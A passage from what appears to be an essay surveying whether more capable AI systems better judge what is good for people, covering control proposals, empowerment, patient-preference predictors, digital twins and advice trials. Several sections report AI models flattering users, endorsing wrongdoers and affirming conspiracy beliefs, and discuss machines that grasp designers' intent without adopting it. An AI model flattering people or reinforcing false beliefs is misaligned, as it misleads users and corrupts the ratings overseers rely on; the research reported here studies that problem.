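| 2 | Act freely to get as much satisfaction as possible from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and drop them next to ant colonies in order to kill them |
| 3 | Study the world in their spare time, but do only the usual jobs for the ants | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and carry on building bridges |
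| 4 | Study the world, but help only by giving the ants information | They can tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain infection |
| 5 | Use what they have learned, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They take over other planets to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth, perhaps missing things they would have liked |
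| 7 | Work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, but its members disagree |

Each rule roughly corresponds to a real proposal for controlling AI. For example, the humans in the fourth memoir resemble an AI system that only answers questions, and the council does what a machine would do under coherent extrapolated volition or assistance games.

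Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. An ant that understood space travel would be so unlike real ants that we might learn nothing from its wishes about what they want. The council could set aside the ants' wishes and try to give them more pleasure and less pain. But then it would be following its own theory of what is good for ants, and the ants would no longer be directing it.

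His doubt is convincing about spaceships, but much less so about the fungus. The humans can know that a colony is better off without the infection even if they don't know what an ant would want if it understood infection. Similarly, a vet can vaccinate a puppy without knowing what it would want if it understood vaccines. The hard cases are those where the helper offers a new kind of life instead of removing a threat to the existing one.

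People also differ from ants in that they can learn from explanations. Conitzer replies that some things may be permanently beyond us, noting that after a century physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics. But a superintelligence could often describe its options by their effects on our lives, as doctors do for patients who don't understand their medicines. The comparison with ants is accurate only for options whose effects we couldn't understand either, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

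Conitzer suggests that if there are objective moral truths, we might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, which would be better at discovering them. He then asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. A superintelligence that is better at discovering moral truths is not necessarily better at knowing what is good for us.

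### Learning a goal and caring about it

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more optimistic. He starts from Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Even the goal of making paperclips is vague, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold any paper. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

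Petersen argues that a machine could learn that its goal is wrong by using coherence as the standard. People often begin with a vague aim, such as being happy, and make it more definite by fitting it together with everything else they believe and want, and a machine could do the same. Petersen is responding to the objection that if a machine judges its goal by some standard, meeting that standard looks like its real goal.

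Petersen then argues that a coherent machine would consider other people's goals. To carry out long plans, it has to cooperate with its future self. But software can be copied and rewritten, so there would be no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goals. It would likewise see itself as its designers' successor and ask why they wanted paperclips. They presumably wanted to hold paper together, which requires paper and people. The designers' own goals are bound up with other people's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's. Petersen thinks this may simply be what ethical reasoning is.

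He gives only about a 30% chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical in this way. One reason is that its goal might be simple enough to need no interpretation, such as making as many copies as possible of an exactly specified object.

A machine could also know exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their goals. Humans know that natural selection shaped them to have descendants, and many of them use contraception anyway. Similarly, a good con artist has to understand what the victim wants, and uses that knowledge against them.

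A machine's makers have to give it its motives before it is clever enough to understand the instruction "do what I mean". If they get the motives slightly wrong, the machine may later understand perfectly what they had intended, but that understanding won't give it a reason to change. This problem looked even harder when researchers expected to write goals out in code. Developers don't have to do that for systems that learn from human writing, but good behaviour in training is still better evidence that a system knows what they want than that it will keep doing it.

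The rules of an assistance game give the machine the same score as the person. These games can therefore show how a machine that cared about a person should use what it knows, but not how to build a machine that cares.

### Protecting people's options

Perhaps a helper could protect your ability to get whatever you turn out to want, without having to find out what is good for you. Similarly, a host might give a guest a key and a map without asking where they are going.

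In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is roughly how many different futures someone can reliably bring about by their own actions. If every action has a predictable result,

empowerment = log₂(number of situations the person can reach)

Someone who can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a helper unlocks a door to eight more rooms, their empowerment rises to 4 bits. The helper has to know where the doors lead, but not which room the person likes.

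Yuqing Du and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to build assistants, including one that helped people land a simulated spacecraft without inferring where they wanted to land it. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues found a way to estimate a similar quantity in more complicated settings, such as a game where two players cook together. In 2025 Evan Ellis and colleagues trained a programming assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also describe their block-building robot as "maximally empowering", because it lets the person reach any goal, regardless of the robot's initial beliefs.

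A weakness of this measure is that it treats all options as equally valuable, so eight empty cupboards add as much to it as eight rooms full of friends. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, avoid this by asking which freedoms matter. They build on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge people's circumstances by what they are really able to do and be. On their account, an AI system must not push anyone below a minimum level of basic abilities, such as being healthy, having relationships and having some control over their surroundings. It must also respect the person's own plan for their life, so it shouldn't force someone to rest if they are free to take a holiday but prefer to work.

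This is a more plausible account of what to protect, but it brings back the questions that the proposal was meant to avoid. Somebody has to decide which abilities are basic, much as an objective list theorist decides what goes on the list. To help someone with their life plan, the system also has to tell their considered values from passing desires, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone. London and Heidari limit their account to adults who are competent to make their own decisions, so it gives little guidance on babies, animals or people with advanced dementia.

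People also sometimes want fewer options. Someone who is trying to stop smoking may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, but a helper that maximised her options would keep them within reach. Marrying, having a child and joining a monastery all rule out other ways of living, and part of the value of having options is being able to give some up. A helper could respect that choice, but it would then be acting on what the person wants rather than maximising her options.

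In 2025, Claire Yang and colleagues found that, in small simulated worlds, an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could also greatly reduce another's. Options that a person has only because a powerful helper keeps them open can disappear when it stops, so the person may still be dominated in Pettit's sense.

The proposal works best for preventing large, irreversible losses. A vet who knew nothing about what a puppy enjoys, and wanted only to keep its options open, would still vaccinate it against parvovirus, because death would end all its options. The proposal would give the same vet little guidance about treating an old dog's cancer, since extra days add options whether or not the dog enjoys them.

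## Trials and usage studies of AI acting for people

Millions of people already ask AI systems what to do about their health, their jobs and their relationships. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of writing and can hold a conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Language models have become far better at mathematics and programming in the last few years, so researchers can test the argument about intelligence on a real helper by checking whether models that get better at reasoning also get better at knowing what is good for a particular person.

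The ideal experiment would give an older model and a newer one the same facts about the same people, then check which model judged more accurately what was good for them. Hardly any researchers have tried this. Most have tested one model at a time, looking at whether it can predict what people would say, whether people who take its advice are better off, and how people use it outside experiments.

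### Predicting which treatment a patient would want

Relatives correctly predict a patient's choice of treatment only about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting it from surveys of people with a similar background instead, but critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested training a language model on material from the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the idea, describes this material as the patient's digital footprint, such as their social media posts. Most people post very little about treatments such as ventilators, so the model would have to infer their treatment preferences from posts about other parts of their lives.

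Two years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were still working on a full prototype. The closest thing to a test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It tested several methods, whose predictions were right up to 70.6% of the time. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a language model could predict patients' preferences, and their prototype used somewhat different techniques.

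The prototype's score of 70.6% is slightly better than the relatives' average, but the relatives answered different questions about different patients. To judge the score, we would also need to know how accurate it would be to always give the most common answer. And because the prototype wasn't a personalised language model, its score isn't evidence of whether better language models make better proxies.

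Critics whom Earp and colleagues discuss point out that a language model in this role can change its answer because of irrelevant features of the question, such as how politely someone words it. Earp and colleagues reply that wording affects people's judgements too, and that only experiments can settle whether models or people are more reliable.

The experiments are hard to design because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction was right, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Researchers would make a prediction from older information, then compare it with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, if possible, after recovering. The ethicists Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor to draft a statement of wishes while the person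 can still correct it. This seems the better use for now, since the person could fix a wrong guess in a few minutes.

A system that perfectly predicted a person's choices could still be wrong about what is good for that person. For example, a perfect model of the emergency staff surveyed in 1994 would have reproduced their mistake about life with a spinal cord injury.

### Digital twins

Survey researchers have tested the prediction of people's answers on a larger scale. They give a language model the transcript of an interview with someone, or the person's answers to hundreds of questions, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They call such a model a digital twin.

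In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. People don't answer a survey identically when they take it twice, so the researchers allowed for each person's own inconsistency:

normalised accuracy = (how often the twin matches the person) ÷ (how often the person matches their own earlier answers)

If you repeat 80% of your answers two weeks later and your AI twin gets 68% of all your answers right, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a long-running survey of Americans' opinions and circumstances, and twins that also had survey answers scored 0.86. The twins scored only 0.66 on economic games, where people make choices about money.

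*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is less encouraging. It tested twins on questions unlike the ones they had been built from, and measured how close their answers came to the person's. The two sets of results use different scales, so each column in this table should be read on its own:

| What the model had to go on | Interview twins | *Funhouse Mirrors* twins |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed personal information | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.748 |
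| Demographic facts only, such as age and sex | 0.74 | 0.746 |
| Nothing (random answers) | not given | 0.629 |

In the interview study, giving the model more information about the person helped considerably. In the later study, it made no detectable difference once the model had the demographic facts, so the twins may have been relying mostly on stereotypes. The best twins scored 0.748 and random answers scored 0.629, so the twins covered only about a third of the distance between random answers and a perfect score: (0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (1 − 0.629) = 0.32.

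The subject of the questions may explain part of the difference. Someone who talks about their life for two hours will probably mention their family, religion and politics, which are also topics in opinion surveys. Treatment after a stroke is further from anything most people have discussed. If twins rely on stereotypes to predict these treatment choices, they will be wrong about the few patients who want something unusual.

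A twin could leave the hard questions to the person. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered a survey question itself only if it was more than 75% confident, which happened 51.1% of the time, and otherwise passed the question on. Its own answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That error is fairly small, but always choosing the middle of the scale would give an average error of only 1.71 points if people's answers were spread evenly, and less if they clustered near the middle. An error of one point can also turn mild agreement into indifference, which matters more in a decision about surgery than in a survey about shopping.

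### Whether newer models give better advice

We can't tell from the twins whether newer models understand people better, because the studies used different questions and different information. *When AI Gives Advice* does compare two generations of models. In two studies with 210 participants, experts compared answers from language models with the most popular replies from strangers on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and rated it as warmer and more effective.

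The experts also preferred GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, to GPT-5, which came out more than a year later and was much better at mathematics and programming. GPT-4o did better on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. This is one comparison of two models, and the experts judged written answers, not the results of following them. But it is some evidence that a model can improve at reasoning without becoming a better adviser.

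A more capable adviser has a clearer advantage with money, since much of the difficulty is technical. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that people who followed AI advice would save, spend and invest more in line with what standard economic models recommend. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation in which most users over 30 who took such advice built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. By contrast, about 40% of the real people who had written the questions had less than $10,000. The AI mentioned liquidity, meaning how easily you can get at your money, in 83% of its answers, though only 6% of users had brought it up.

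Simulated users always follow the advice, and they have no relatives who need to borrow money. Some of the real people may have saved little because they earned little. An economic model also makes assumptions about what people want from their money, so agreement with it is evidence of good advice only for people who want roughly that. The AI did worst when circumstances changed. For example, it had trouble adjusting people's spending after a shock to their income, which is when many people would most want advice.

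### A randomised trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that tested whether advice from AI makes people's lives go better. In the trial, 2,302 British adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about their mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later.

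At the last survey, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because the model tended to offer suggestions even in conversations about hobbies such as gardening. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed its advice.

Straight after the conversation, people who had received advice on a problem felt slightly worse than people who had chatted about hobbies. A few weeks later, there was no detectable difference between the groups. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the followers may have been more ready to change something in their lives.

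The advice may still have been good. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The researchers also combined many questionnaires into a single well-being score, and sensible advice about a sore knee or a difficult manager might not affect that score within three weeks. They found potential harm in 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. Still, the trial counts against the claim that talking to a capable adviser about your problems reliably improves your life.

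One part of the trial bears directly on the weak reading of the argument, because it varied the information the model had about people but not its reasoning ability. For about half of the people with a problem, the researchers gave the model their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. The extra information made the model a little more useful to these people, who followed its advice 77.7% of the time, against 73.6% for the others with a problem, and reported slightly higher well-being at the end. But even they did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

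GPT-4o is now an old model. Repeating the trial with a current model, the same questions and the same follow-up would be a straightforward way to test whether greater capability helps. The researchers would also need a comparison group that talked to nobody.

### Feeling understood

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see a model differently when it has information about them. Once a day for five days, 992 people talked with a model about relationships. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day. People's views of how competent, useful and close the model was changed over the week, mostly because they kept using it, and much less because of any information it had about them.

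Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, similarly found that over three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by a model that kept no record of their previous conversations. The model couldn't have learned about them from one session to the next, so perhaps they got better at explaining themselves or grew used to its manner.

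A person's sense of being understood is therefore weak evidence that a model understands them. This matters because the easiest way to check on a helper is to ask the people it serves whether they are satisfied, and companies can ask millions of them. Neither experiment measured whether the models became more accurate at identifying people's interests.

### Flattery

Flattery is another reason to distrust people's ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on thousands of requests for advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models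 sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

In one experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment with invented quarrels, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect.

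It is less clear that the flattering model made people's judgement worse. People on the forum had agreed about who was at fault in the invented quarrels, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones, and some of those who refused to apologise may not have been at fault. The experiments also had no neutral model, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite.

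Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral model, which offered several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering model did not make them blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral model did. In the three-week trial, though, users of the flattering model were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral model. They spent no less time with others. The lower satisfaction may mean that friends seem like harder work just after talking to a model that always agrees.

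Many people still choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people talked to three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Some people may reasonably go to a model for comfort, knowing that its opinion isn't impartial. The danger is greater for those who mistake comfort for impartial advice, as many of Cheng's participants did when they called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

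Companies train models on people's ratings, so a shared taste for flattery can make the next model more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively, and said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A more capable model trained this way might get better at finding out what pleases people, even when it isn't good for them.

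Developers can also train models to flatter less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found flattery in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to flatter people who argued with it. Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, flattered people in relationship conversations about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

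The two models also differ in other ways, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Making a model less flattering also doesn't give it more information about the person. When someone says that their partner is cruel, the model can avoid false certainty, but it still has only one side of the story and can't determine whether the claim is true.

### When people hand over their judgement

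Trials usually last a few weeks at most and involve paid participants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, using an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or act against those values. They call this disempowerment.

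About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) could seriously distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude agreed that their family and the government were conspiring against them. This was the most common severe problem. At least moderate potential for disempowerment was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (less than 1%).

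In some cases, people asked Claude to write every message to a partner or someone they were dating, and seem to have sent the messages word for word. A few came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Someone who sends a love letter usually wants it to express what they feel, and Claude could only guess at that, even if it wrote exactly what they asked for and perhaps more eloquently than they could have.

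People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were much lower than average when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. But when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Approval can therefore reveal some mistakes about what a person wanted, but not when the helper has also misled the person about the facts.

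These figures are rough. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a rating that confused moderate with severe would still count as a match. When a problem occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, even a very low false-alarm rate can inflate the total. The study could also undercount problems, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and missed anyone who regretted the advice but never told Claude. Some people also delegate decisions for good reasons, as when a tired parent asks what to cook. The study measures how often people hand over decisions that seem important to them, but it usually can't show whether this left them worse off.

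Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of disempowerment became more common over this period, while Anthropic was releasing more capable models. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. And as newer models made fewer simple errors, users would have had less reason to complain about those, so a larger share of ratings would have come from personal conversations. Given these other possible explanations, the trend isn't good evidence that greater capability makes disempowerment worse, though it also doesn't support the idea that more capable models reliably serve people better.

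### How models judge harm to disabled people

Doctors tend to underestimate how good disabled people's lives are, and a model trained on human writing might have picked up the same mistake. The closest available research is about how models judge insults. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. They had AI models score how toxic and how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) each comment was and explain the scores. They then recruited 190 people to rate the same comments and assess the models' explanations.

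"Cold, Calculated, and Condescending", a study of how AI models identify and explain ableism, found that the models rated comments as less toxic than disabled people did and scored ableism erratically. The title describes how the models' explanations came across. Disabled people's ratings deserve particular weight because much of the harm in an insult is how it feels to the person it is aimed at. A model could reproduce a dictionary definition of ableism and still fail to flag "you're so brave for going shopping" as potentially hurtful.

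*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) cites research in which models attached unwarranted emotional associations to words for disabilities. It suggests that the harm often comes from assumptions in everyday writing rather than open hatred. If so, giving a model more of the same writing may not correct those assumptions, but a model that reasons better might detect that they conflict with what disabled people report.

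Phutane and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on recognising insults, which is a different task from judging someone's quality of life. Researchers could run a more direct test cheaply by asking several generations of models to predict how people with spinal cord injuries rate their own quality of life, then comparing the predictions with real ratings. They should ask about particular people and leave out the well-known surveys, whose results are probably in the models' training data.

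### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it in training. Anthropic says that good guidance, under the constitution, includes being honest and helping to "preserve user autonomy". In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being and to avoid both flattery and paternalism. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour their autonomy.

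The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells the model not to flatter people or always agree with them. If a conversation seems to conflict with someone's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect their decision.

Both companies therefore want their models to warn people and then let them choose, much as Mill would have wanted. This is sensible for a helper that may have misunderstood the person, because a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken refusal. It also fits the result from the study of off-switch games that a person can safely decide alone if the machine can tell them everything relevant it has observed. But this approach assumes the user can weigh a warning, and a model often can't tell whether it is talking to a competent adult, a frightened teenager or someone having a breakdown. Sharma and colleagues argue that when someone is in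 acute danger, their safety should come before their independence.

The constitution also says that it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude should just write it. This is close to Railton's idea that your good is what a better-informed version of you would want for you, and it is just as hard to apply. The people who sent Claude's messages to their partners probably seemed as happy with its help at the time as the people who wanted code. To tell them apart, Claude would have had to find out whether they cared about using their own words, most obviously by asking them.
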